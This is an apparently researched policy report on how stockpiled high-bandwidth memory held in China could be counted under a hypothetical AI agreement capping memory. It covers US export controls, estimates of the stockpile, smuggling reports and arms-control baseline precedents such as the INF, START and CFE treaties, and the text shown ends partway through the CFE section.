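# Declaring stockpiled high-bandwidth memory under an AI agreement that caps memory

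## High-bandwidth memory, the December 2024 controls and the idea of a memory cap

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of stacked chips that sit directly beside a processor and feed it data very quickly. Nearly all processors for artificial intelligence (AI) in large data centres depend on it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). In December 2024 the US government restricted HBM sales to China. Chinese buyers had anticipated the restriction and bought heavily, mostly from Samsung. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at 13 million units.

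That stock would matter under a hypothetical agreement in which states limit the memory each may hold for AI. Any such limit would have to start from a count of existing memory. If the count missed a few million units in warehouses, the limit would be based on a wrong figure from the start.

### What an HBM stack is

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. Micron's technical brief *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* describes a stack of four or eight DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry) on top of a base die, which handles the connection to the processor. About 5,000 vertical connections through the silicon of each layer carry signals and power. The memory maker sells the stack as one finished unit. A packaging firm then solders several stacks and a processor onto a silicon interposer, a thin slab with very fine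 wiring, to make an accelerator, a processor package built for AI work. A loose stack is one that nobody has yet mounted in such a package.

A stack's capacity, in gigabytes (GB), is the amount of data it holds. Its bandwidth, in gigabytes a second (GB/s), is the rate at which data can move in or out. Huawei's accelerators use HBM2E, an improved version of the second HBM generation. Each HBM2E stack has 1,024 data lines, and each line carries up to 3.2 gigabits a second, for a total of about 3,277 gigabits a second. Since a byte is eight bits, the bandwidth is about 410 GB/s. A device of GDDR6, the memory common on graphics cards, runs each line five times as fast but has only 32 lines, so it reaches 64 GB/s. The interposer makes room for HBM's many data lines. Micron explains that a conventional circuit board has room for only about 384 in all.

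An HBM2E stack with four memory dies holds 8 GB and one with eight holds 16 GB. Both have the same number of data lines and therefore the same bandwidth. They are also the same height, because the manufacturer makes the top die of the four-die version thicker. Somebody counting stacks by eye could misjudge the gigabytes by a factor of two. Older parts widen the range. AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps* lists Samsung's HBM2 stacks at 4 or 8 GB and 205 to 307 GB/s. The label "16 GB" is itself a convention that leaves out the extra cells for error-correction data, which bring the stack's physical total to 18 GB.

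AI accelerators need this bandwidth because their processors can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, a problem engineers have called the "memory wall" since the 1990s. Suppose a language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fill 40 GB, and the processor must read all of them once for every fragment of a word it produces. Six HBM2E stacks, with a combined bandwidth of about 2,450 GB/s, can deliver the parameters in 16 milliseconds. The largest GDDR6 arrangement in Micron's comparison, at 768 GB/s, needs 52 milliseconds. Real systems serve many users at once, so the example shows the mechanism and not a typical speed. An expensive processor sits idle during the wait, and buyers pay a good deal to avoid that. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by Dylan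 Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

### The rule of December 2024

The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China since October 2022, but Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately and mount it beside processors of their own design. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department acted to stop this. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the terms in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau said it acted because China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM.

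The rule identifies controlled memory by its "memory bandwidth density", which is a stack's bandwidth in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. Memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China, Macau and the other countries under US arms embargo. The Bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. It said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The Bureau reviews licence applications for exports to buyers headquartered in China with a presumption of denial. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because the Korean firms make their memory with American equipment.

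A licence exception allows some exports of HBM with the lowest bandwidth density, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship directly to the site that will package it. Distributors may not take part. The finished chip must stay below the performance limits for controlled AI processors. If the packaging site belongs to a firm from outside the United States and its allies, the site must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who compares the number of stacks in them with the number shipped. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report an unresolved discrepancy to the Bureau within 60 days. US law therefore already requires companies, on a small scale, to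 reconcile the HBM stacks they send with those returned.

HBM2E falls under the control by the rule's own definition, although Patel and colleagues wrote that the rule covers "anything more advanced than HBM2E", which would exclude HBM2E itself. Micron lists its HBM2E stack as at most 11 by 10 millimetres, or 110 square millimetres. Dividing the stack's bandwidth of 410 GB/s by that area gives about 3.7 GB/s per square millimetre, which is nearly twice the threshold and also too high for the licence exception. The stack would have to cover more than 205 square millimetres to fall below the threshold. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* used other assumptions about area and speed and got 3.7 to 4.6, which leads to the same conclusion. Another SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, also treats loose HBM2E as banned.

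CSIS and The Next Platform both reach the right result for HBM2E, but they make a different mistake in giving 3.3 as the threshold of the control, when it is the ceiling of the exception. The mistake matters only for older HBM2, which The Next Platform puts at about 3.1. HBM2 stacks also need a licence, but they can qualify for the exception if the sale meets all the conditions.

The rule covers HBM2E, the generation that Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled. This gives any later inventory a natural cut-off, because foreign suppliers could not go on selling HBM2E to China, but the cut-off is not a single date. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters of HBM did not have to comply until 31 December, and sales in the weeks between were lawful. Shipments already in transit on 6 January 2025 had until 3 February to arrive. "Pre-control stock" below means HBM that a holder acquired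 before these restrictions applied, whatever has happened to it since.

The control covers only loose stacks. Once a packaging firm has mounted the HBM beside a processor, the package falls under separate rules for chips, which depend on the processor's performance. Grunewald and Akula criticise this as a gap, since controlled memory can be exported in a package with a weak processor. The HBM entry was still on the US control list in late 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a new control on foreign data centres, which the Bureau released on 16 November, applies to the other items in the same category but not to loose HBM.

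### The earlier restrictions on Huawei

For Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, "before the controls" can also mean before a separate set of restrictions imposed in 2020. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration restricted the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs, on the ground that TSMC relied on US equipment. In August 2020 the Commerce Department extended the restriction to Huawei's purchases of ready-made chips that other companies had designed, if those chips were made with US technology. These chips include memory from South Korea.

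The 2020 restrictions applied to sales to Huawei, while the 2024 rule applied to HBM itself. According to CSIS, no US control kept HBM from China as a whole in the years between. In 2023, another Chinese company could lawfully buy Samsung's stacks, but Huawei needed a licence. Samsung's memory still reached Huawei. *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C and found HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix. According to the same article, both suppliers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Patel and colleagues' explanation is that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, who passed the memory on.

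A stack can therefore count as pre-control stock by the December 2024 date and still have reached its present owner in breach of the 2020 restrictions. Whether a sale broke those restrictions would depend on its terms and on what the seller knew. The legal history ought not to matter for an inventory of memory, because the stack works equally well either way. However, the owner might hesitate to declare stacks whose route would embarrass a supplier or expose an intermediary.

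### Memory as the thing to limit

Published draft agreements on AI limit training computation (the total number of calculations used to produce a model) or chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, includes a register of chips. A memory cap would instead limit the total HBM that a party may hold or use for AI.

Regulators have already used memory as a measure for individual products. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule allowing case-by-case review of certain AI chip exports to China, provided the chip is below both a processing performance limit and a total DRAM bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s. The rule does not count the total memory a country holds.

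The argument for capping total HBM is that few companies make it, it leaves the factory as a separate, countable object, and accelerators perform badly without it. The research institute Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. One objection is that memory does no calculating, so two parties with equal memory could have very unequal processors. Developers can also fall back on slower kinds of memory, though performance suffers. Patel and colleagues consider those kinds unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at large scale, but a cap would strengthen the incentive to try. Some HBM also ends up in products that have little to do with AI. The Bureau's 2024 rule made allowance for stacks that go into consumer electronics, and the drafters of a cap would have to decide whether to do the same.

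In its simplest form the quantity under the cap is a sum over every stack the party holds:

M = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here n is the number of stacks and each c is the capacity of one stack in gigabytes. The party complies as long as M does not exceed the agreed limit. Negotiators could use bandwidth instead of capacity, in which case an 8 GB and a 16 GB stack of HBM2E would count equally, whereas by capacity the second counts twice as much. Either measure should include stacks mounted in accelerators as well as loose ones. US export law treats the two differently, but the cap should not, because installing a stack in an accelerator does not change the party's total.

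Inspectors could not recount millions of stacks every month, so a workable arrangement would count them once and then record changes. The baseline is the agreed starting inventory, and the data date is the single day on which the declared holdings must be accurate. Using one date for every site prevents stacks from being counted twice or missed. If a warehouse reported its contents as of 1 March and an accelerator factory as of 1 April, a batch that moved from the warehouse to the factory in March would appear twice. If the dates were reversed, it would not appear at all. After the data date, the parties would add new production and imports to the baseline and subtract exports and destroyed stacks.

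Monitoring memory factories would supply much of the information for those later entries. It would detect new stacks as they left the production line, but it could not detect a stack that left the line in 2023 and has been in storage since, because that stack generates no production record after the baseline. If the baseline omits the stack, no later entry corrects the omission.

Suppose a party holds 3 million stacks of 16 GB each on the data date but declares only 2 million. Its baseline is then 32 million GB, although it actually holds 48 million GB. Over the next two years it acquires another 500,000 stacks of the same size, all monitored and correctly recorded, so its recorded total is 40 million GB. If the cap is 40 million GB, the party appears to be exactly at the limit but actually holds 56 million GB, 40% more than allowed. The million undeclared stacks would be enough for 125,000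 accelerators with eight stacks each, the number in an Ascend 910C.

The gap does not grow, which makes the problem somewhat less serious. If the cap allowed large amounts of newer memory, a million hidden stacks of HBM2E would be a small share of the total, and that share would shrink as the hardware aged. But the hidden stacks could make the cap ineffective if it were tight or froze holdings near their present level.

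## How much foreign HBM China acquired and what became of it

Neither the Chinese buyers nor the Korean suppliers have published a count of the HBM that reached China before the controls. The available figures come from unnamed industry sources and research firms' estimates, some of which build on one another. The sources and firms agree that Chinese firms bought a great deal and that most of it came from Samsung. It is much less certain how many of those stacks are still loose and who owns them.

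### The buying of 2024

The stockpiling became public four months before the controls. In *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters on 6 August that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year because they expected US restrictions. One of their three sources said China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Samsung declined to comment. Mobile World Live's *China stockpiling drives Samsung memory sales jump* adds that the source gave no figure for 2023, so the 30% does not show how sharply purchases had risen.

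Converting a share of revenue into a number of stacks requires Samsung's total HBM revenue and its price per stack. The only Samsung sales figure Mobile World Live gives, 21.7 trillion won ($15.8 billion) in the second quarter, covers all of the company's memory. China's share of the stacks was probably above 30%, since Chinese buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, then two generations old, and older memory usually sells for less. Yang and colleagues wrote that the volume and value of the stock were hard to estimate.

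According to their report, the buyers ranged from the internet company Tencent to satellite manufacturers, and one source named Haawking, a chip-design startup. The report also helps explain why the memory came from Samsung. Micron had refrained from selling HBM to China since 2023, and SK Hynix was concentrating on newer types and had sold its whole output for the year. Patel and colleagues add that Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western accelerators.

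CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) describes Huawei's reserves, drawing on government and industry sources and, by its own account, previously private information about the company. According to a summary in the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*, Huawei learned of the planned American controls in August 2024 and made most of its purchases from Samsung between then and December. Industry insiders thought Huawei might have brought in at least a year's worth of HBM through shell companies. Yang and colleagues date the buying to early 2024, so August probably marks an acceleration. *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, a think tank that supports export controls, also refers to a year's worth of HBM and attributes the stockpiling to leaks of the plan nearly six months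 before the controls.

A "year's worth" depends on how many accelerators Huawei meant to make and how much memory each needed. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 GB, or four stacks of 16 GB, and the 910C has eight such stacks. Patel and colleagues' estimate of output for 2024, mostly 910Bs, would make a year's worth somewhat over 2 million stacks. Their forecast for 2025 would make it nearly 6 million. The two organisations also disagree about Huawei's stock of processor dies from TSMC. CSIS counted 2 million and SemiAnalysis 2.9 million, so estimates of this kind can differ by almost half even when both sides give a number.

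### The estimate of 13 million stacks

Later work relies on SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million stacks. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had delivered 11.4 million of these directly to China, and that the rest came from other suppliers or by other routes. Samsung shipped about 7 million of its stacks, or 61%, between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. If every stack holds 16 GB, as Epoch AI assumes, the total is 208 million GB.

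SemiAnalysis has not published how it arrived at these numbers. It might have used customs records, suppliers' accounts or industry contacts, each of which would have its own errors. The firm sells its research by subscription, so it gains attention from striking figures, though it also loses customers if the figures turn out wrong. The article also argues for stricter enforcement and says that no HBM should reach China. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders cannot check it, and negotiators could hardly ask a government to accept it as a statement of what its companies own.

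The period in which the 7 million stacks left Samsung is also unclear. Patel and colleagues call it a one-month gap, which fits the rule's December dates, but they also say that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". Samsung would have shipped about 240,000 stacks a day over the month, or about 76,000 a day over the last quarter of 2024. In its model of Chinese production, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator. If Samsung's timing was at all similar, most of these stacks must have come from existing stock or from production under way before the announcement.

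Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or more than $140 each. The total is about 6% of Samsung's memory sales in the second quarter of 2024, so the sale is financially plausible but too small to confirm or rule out from the company's published accounts.

How much of the total went to Huawei is also uncertain. An earlier SemiAnalysis text, circulating by April 2025 and preserved in the forum post *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, gave the same figure of 13 million stacks but assigned all of them to Huawei, whereas the September article assigns them to China as a whole. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million but assumes that 80% reached Huawei, which would leave 2.6 million with other firms. That assumption is consistent with the range of buyers in the Reuters report.

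Epoch AI also says Huawei built up the stock in the last few months of 2024, whereas Reuters found heavy buying from the start of that year. The publications that give the 13 million figure all share a single estimate, and its qualifications have changed as others have repeated it.

### What the Ascend 910C teardowns established

The physical evidence is the Samsung and SK Hynix HBM2E that TechInsights found in the Ascend 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and released its first analyses to subscribers. It had examined the older 910B the year before. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TSMC had made the processor dies and that multiple samples contained the foreign parts.

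These findings show that memory from both Korean makers ended up in Huawei's leading product of 2025, and unlike the purchase estimates, they do not depend on anyone's recollection or interests. They support the anonymous source who told Reuters in 2024 that Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E. They also show that Huawei used memory from SK Hynix, which Reuters' sources had described as less reliant on the Chinese market.

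The samples are much weaker evidence of each supplier's share. "Multiple samples" might mean two packages or twenty, and TechInsights presumably examined the ones it could get. If only one 910C in ten contained SK Hynix memory, three packages chosen at random would still include at least one of these 27% of the time. So if a small sample contains SK Hynix memory, SK Hynix may have supplied either a small or a large part of the stock. The teardowns do not contradict Grunewald and Akula's view that Huawei has relied mainly on Samsung and to a lesser extent on SK Hynix.

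A teardown cannot show when a stack was bought either. A stack that Samsung made in 2023 could have gone to its first Chinese buyer that year, in the rush of December 2024, or through a smuggler in 2025, and it would look the same inside the package. A teardown also cannot show how many loose stacks the accelerator's maker still has in storage.

SK Hynix repeated in November 2026 that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. That denial and Samsung's earlier one cover only Huawei, so they do not rule out large sales to other Chinese companies. Both companies also depend on American equipment and customers, which gives them a strong commercial reason to distance themselves from Huawei.

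### How many accelerators Huawei made

A cap would cover mounted stacks as well as loose ones, so the main question about the pre-control stock is how much of it has moved from warehouses into accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, most of them 910Bs. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. At eight stacks each, the 910Cs alone would contain 5.2 million stacks.

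Other reporting gives a much lower figure. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report, citing people familiar with the matter, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which would need only 2.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had either built the 2.8 million stacks that make up the difference into 910Cs or could still have been holding them. Patel and colleagues reject an even lower figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, arguing that it underestimates both Huawei's reserve of TSMC dies and the capacity of SMIC, the Chinese foundry that now makes most of Huawei's processors.

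Epoch AI estimates total Ascend production in 2025 at 800,000, very close to the SemiAnalysis figure. This gives the SemiAnalysis figure less support than an independent estimate would, because Epoch AI takes several other inputs from SemiAnalysis, including the size of the original stock. The low figure is also open to doubt, because it comes from unnamed people who gave round numbers for a plan for the following year.

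The low figure still helps check the purchases. Chinese manufacturers had shipped little HBM by 2025, so almost all the memory in that year's 910Cs must have been foreign. About 300,000 of them would have needed at least 2.4 million foreign stacks, not counting the 910Bs or anything left in storage. China therefore probably bought several million stacks, even if SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million is wrong. SemiAnalysis is the only source for a figure that high.

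### Whether the stock ran out

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. They wrote that without more of it, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026, because CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Their own figures seem inconsistent with foreign HBM running out by the end of 2025, since subtracting the stacks used in Huawei's estimated output from 13 million leaves several million.

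Epoch AI later estimated that the stock would run out in 2026. In its model, Huawei enters the year with enough pre-control HBM for 280,000 910Cs. That is about 2.8 million loose stacks, because the model assumes that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. Epoch AI also allows for the possibility that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved some of its own. This speculative assumption raises the remainder by about half, to enough for 430,000 accelerators, or about 4.3 million stacks. Neither figure includes the 20% of the original purchases that Epoch AI assigns to other companies.

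Both dates come from models. Huawei's total output does not show which is right, because some of its chips now use a different kind of memory. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, well above the million that Patel and colleagues had thought out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that half of these use slower memory that is not HBM. It attributes 430,000 of the other 750,000 to the old stock and memory smuggled in 2025, 240,000 to Chinese-made HBM and 80,000 to newly smuggled HBM.

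Prices provide some indirect evidence. In September 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that the price of a 910C board had risen to more than 110,000 yuan, from about 90,000 at the start of the year. The 910C was getting scarcer but was still on sale nine months after the stockpile was forecast to run out. That fits Epoch AI's account better than it fits a stockpile that ran out in December 2025. But the evidence is weak, because sellers could have been working through finished boards, and the price of every Ascend rose that year.

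A general shortage of HBM in China would not show that the stockpiled HBM2E was gone. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest accelerator with conventional HBM, the Ascend 950DT, has four memory positions. Even its smaller version needs a 24 GB stack in each, with the bandwidth of HBM3 or better. The stockpiled stacks hold 16 GB and are too slow. Huawei could therefore be short of HBM3 while still owning HBM2E that it can use only in an older product, the 910C. If it stopped making the 910C, the leftover stacks might stay in storage for years.

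### Foreign memory after the controls

Foreign HBM kept reaching China after December 2024. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied packages containing HBM to Chinese customers. They say SemiAnalysis reported the trade privately in late January 2025 and publicly afterwards. They believe the trade then stopped, because the companies' revenues returned to normal, but they say other sources of smuggled memory might remain.

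Epoch AI estimated the size of this trade from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It treated all revenue above a normal level as sales of restricted HBM, converted it to gigabytes at $15 each, and assumed that 80% went to Huawei. For 2025, this gave enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. Every step adds uncertainty, starting with the assumption that a jump in a distributor's revenue must come from HBM, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. Its estimate for 2026 is 7.7 million GB, enough for 80,000 of the smaller 950DTs, which would be only about 4% of the capacity of the original stock.

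By September 2026 Chinese chipmakers in general were turning to the grey market, according to three people who spoke to Reuters for the report in The Standard. The chipmakers typically paid several times as much as buyers elsewhere. This raised the prices of finished products. Within two months, Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50%, to more than 250,000 yuan.

Two months later, The Information published *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, a South Korean account of that article, relays its description of a growing trade in Samsung and SK Hynix memory that goes mainly to Huawei's customers. A broker said that a stack of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, now cost about $4,000 in China, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. An accelerator needs six to eight stacks, so its memory alone would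 cost $24,000 to $32,000. One smuggler complained that several competitors had started using his route. He planned to sell most of his stake in the business because he expected the authorities to notice.

According to the same account, Huawei told some customers that its coming Ascend 960DT would rely heavily on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and it advised some who had ordered accelerators to find the memory themselves. If customers followed that advice, internet companies and brokers now own loose stacks, as chip designers do, and a list of holders based on 2024 purchases would be incomplete.

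The trade also includes older memory. iXBT's *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, says that brokers sell stacks removed from old Nvidia accelerators, along with surplus stock from manufacturers that had cancelled or reduced their projects. Removing a stack from an accelerator that was already in China does not add to the country's total, but an inventory could count the stack twice, once in the records for the accelerator and once in a broker's warehouse. Some older Nvidia accelerators use HBM2E, so a loose HBM2E stack may not have come from the 2024 purchases.

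Official figures do not measure the flow either. iXBT reports that by May 2026 South Korean customs had uncovered trade violations worth about $560 million, more than in all of the previous year. About a third involved strategic goods, a category that includes chips and many other goods. The figure also counts only the violations that customs detected.

### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei now sells accelerators whose memory carries Huawei's own brand names. The Standard reports that the Ascend 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, and that Huawei has not said where or how either memory is made. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote that the source was still unnamed in late November and that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

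CXMT is the obvious candidate. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners and planned to manufacture it at large scale in 2026. Grunewald and Akula also thought that CXMT might make most of Huawei's memory, or that Huawei might make it with collaborators. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough memory for about 240,000 950DT accelerators in 2026. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Downing's account, unless memory for a few hundred thousand accelerators counts as less than volume production. The samples show that CXMT can make HBM3, but it may not have made the stacks in the accelerators Huawei sells.

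HiBL 1.0, the memory in Huawei's 950PR, may not be HBM in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, because the 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C for the same 128 GB, and because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. Epoch AI has therefore left the 950PRs planned for 2026, about 750,000 of them, out of its HBM count. An inventory that relied on Huawei's product names would include them.

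HiZQ 2.0 is harder to classify. Its reported bandwidth is in the range of real HBM, and the grey market offers foreign stacks of similar speed, so it could contain foreign silicon despite its brand name. Monitoring CXMT's factories would cover future stacks made there, but not any that came through brokers. A teardown of several 950DTs could identify who made the memory in those samples, as a teardown did for the 910C.

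## How arms-control treaties establish a baseline

Outside estimates of China's foreign HBM could be wrong by millions of stacks, so a memory cap would have to start from what the holders declare. States have made such declarations about missiles, tanks, chemical weapons and nuclear material, and the procedure has been much the same each time. The parties choose a data date, list what they held on that day and where, and exchange the lists. Inspectors visit the listed sites and compare what they find with the list. After that, each party reports changes to its holdings.

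### The INF Treaty, step by step

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments signed it on 8 December 1987 and exchanged a memorandum of data that described their holdings as of 1 November. The full text is in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

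In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, which the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, keeps online, the two sides listed 2,619 missiles, 867 of them American and 1,752 Soviet. Slightly more than half were "non-deployed", meaning they were away from operational bases, for instance in storage or under repair. The treaty required the destruction of stored missiles as well as deployed ones, just as a memory cap would have to cover loose stacks as well as mounted ones.

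The memorandum listed each base separately, with its coordinates and its numbers of missiles and launchers. For many American bases, it also noted how many were spares. Greenham Common in England had 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers. Most Soviet SS-20 bases had nine missiles each, and the others had six. Woensdrecht in the Netherlands appears with zeros in every column. Listing an empty site was still useful because inspectors had the right to visit every base in the memorandum.

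The treaty put the burden of proof on the owner for missiles in closed canisters or in pieces. A launch canister for an intermediate-range ballistic missile counted as a missile unless its owner satisfied the other side that it did not contain one. If a party stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile.

The November list was provisional. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and each side then had 30 days to supply new figures for that date, which inspectors checked. The ban on production began only when the treaty took effect, so both sides could lawfully change their holdings in the seven months before then. They eventually destroyed 2,692 missiles, 73 more than the memorandum's totals, and production in those months may explain part of the difference. The governments also used the interval to correct mistakes. The corrections on the Federation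 of American Scientists site include new dimensions for the launch canister of an American cruise missile.

Once the treaty was in force, intermediate-range missiles could be only at listed locations or in transit between them, and a transit could last no more than 25 days. The owner had to report each move within 48 hours of completing it. A missile anywhere else was a violation whatever the total, so the other side could prove a breach without recounting everything.

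Inspections began on 1 July 1988 and had to finish within 60 days. *First American Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes the routine. Sixteen hours before a team of up to ten people landed, its government sent the host their names and arrival time. The team named the inspection site only after it had arrived. Another chapter on the website quotes the head of the Soviet inspection agency as saying that the host then had nine hours to bring the team there and that the inspection could last 24 hours. The inspectors counted the missiles and compared their number and type with the latest notification, and both sides signed a report. International Information Programs, a US government information service, identifies the first site as Rechitsa, an SS-20 base that the November memorandum listed as having six missiles and six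 launchers.

Inspectors also needed a reliable description of what they were counting, so one American and one Soviet team went to sites where missiles awaited destruction. The American team randomly chose one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment from each missile system, then measured and weighed them. Later teams used these measurements to tell treaty items from other objects. HBM inspectors would also need reference samples, but measuring outer dimensions would not be enough, because 8 GB and 16 GB stacks of HBM2E are the same height.

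Over the 60 days, US teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. Together they recorded 7,681 items. The treaty excluded missile factories from these inspections. Instead, resident inspectors monitored the gates at two plants, Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah. Under a memory agreement, inspectors could similarly count stockpiled memory at storage sites and monitor the gates of memory factories.

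These inspections tested whether each listed site held what its owner had declared. They could not establish that the declarations were complete, because inspectors had no right to enter a site that the other side had never declared. Each government relied on satellites and other intelligence to check completeness. After the baseline, the parties updated all their data every six months and reported each destruction within 48 hours. Each could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, but only to declared and formerly declared sites.

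The other agreements considered here follow a similar sequence on timetables of their own:

| Agreement | Data date | Deadline for the list | First inspections | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 1 September 1990, then the day it took effect in December 1994 | Signature, then 30 days after taking effect | First half of 1995 | Every six months |
| New START (2010) | 5 February 2011, when it took effect | 45 days later | April 2011 | Every six months |
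| CFE Treaty (1990) | Signature, 19 November 1990 | Signature, with 90 days for corrections | Mid-1992 | Every year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | When it takes effect for each state | 30 days later | Promptly after the declaration | Every year, on progress with destruction |
| IAEA safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | Last day of the month in which the state's agreement takes effect | 30 days later | After the initial report | Within 30 days of the end of any month with changes |

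### Unique identifiers in the START treaties

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so once both sides had destroyed their declared missiles in 1991, any missile of that class found later would have been evidence of a violation. A memory cap would permit most stacks, and a lawful stack looks exactly like an unlawful one. The START treaties had the same difficulty, because they limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers without banning them. Their drafters dealt with it partly by numbering the missiles.

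Under START I, each mobile long-range missile had a unique identifier, which its owner entered in the shared data. New START extended this to every missile and heavy bomber it covered. The owner reported changes in location or status, usually within five days, and inspectors could compare the identifier on a missile with the record. A missile with no identifier, or with one that belonged at another base, would have been evidence of a breach, so inspectors could test a long list by checking only a few missiles. The benefit for HBM would depend on whether inspectors could read an identifier on each stack, including after a packaging firm had mounted it.

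START I also settled some counts by agreement. Under the treaty text hosted by Equipo Nizkor, each existing type of missile counts as carrying the number of warheads listed for it in the data memorandum. A launch canister counts as loaded once it first leaves the plant where the missile was installed. The parties gave up some accuracy for rules that were hard to dispute on site. A memory agreement could likewise assign each accelerator model a fixed number of stacks, so that inspectors would count a sealed Ascend 910C as eight stacks without opening it.

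New START also shows how a baseline goes out of date when updating stops. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the one extension it allowed. The duties to exchange data and admit inspectors ended with the treaty, and the shared record of individual missiles becomes more outdated each year. A baseline for pre-control HBM would probably go out of date more slowly, because Chinese firms can no longer lawfully replenish that stock from abroad, but its record of where the stacks were would still become useless quite soon.

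### The CFE Treaty and the equipment east of the Urals

A party can do a great deal before its data date without breaking any rule, as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) showed. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and required them to eliminate any excess. It covered only the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, so parties did not have to count or destroy tanks east of the Urals.

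During the negotiations, the Soviet army moved equipment across that line. A chapter of the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site gives the Soviet figures. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks, 42,400 artillery pieces and 57,800 armoured combat vehicles in the area. On 18 November 1990, the day before signature, it declared 20,694 tanks, 13,828 artillery pieces and 29,348 armoured combat vehicles. The declared total was 55% lower than the 1988 total.

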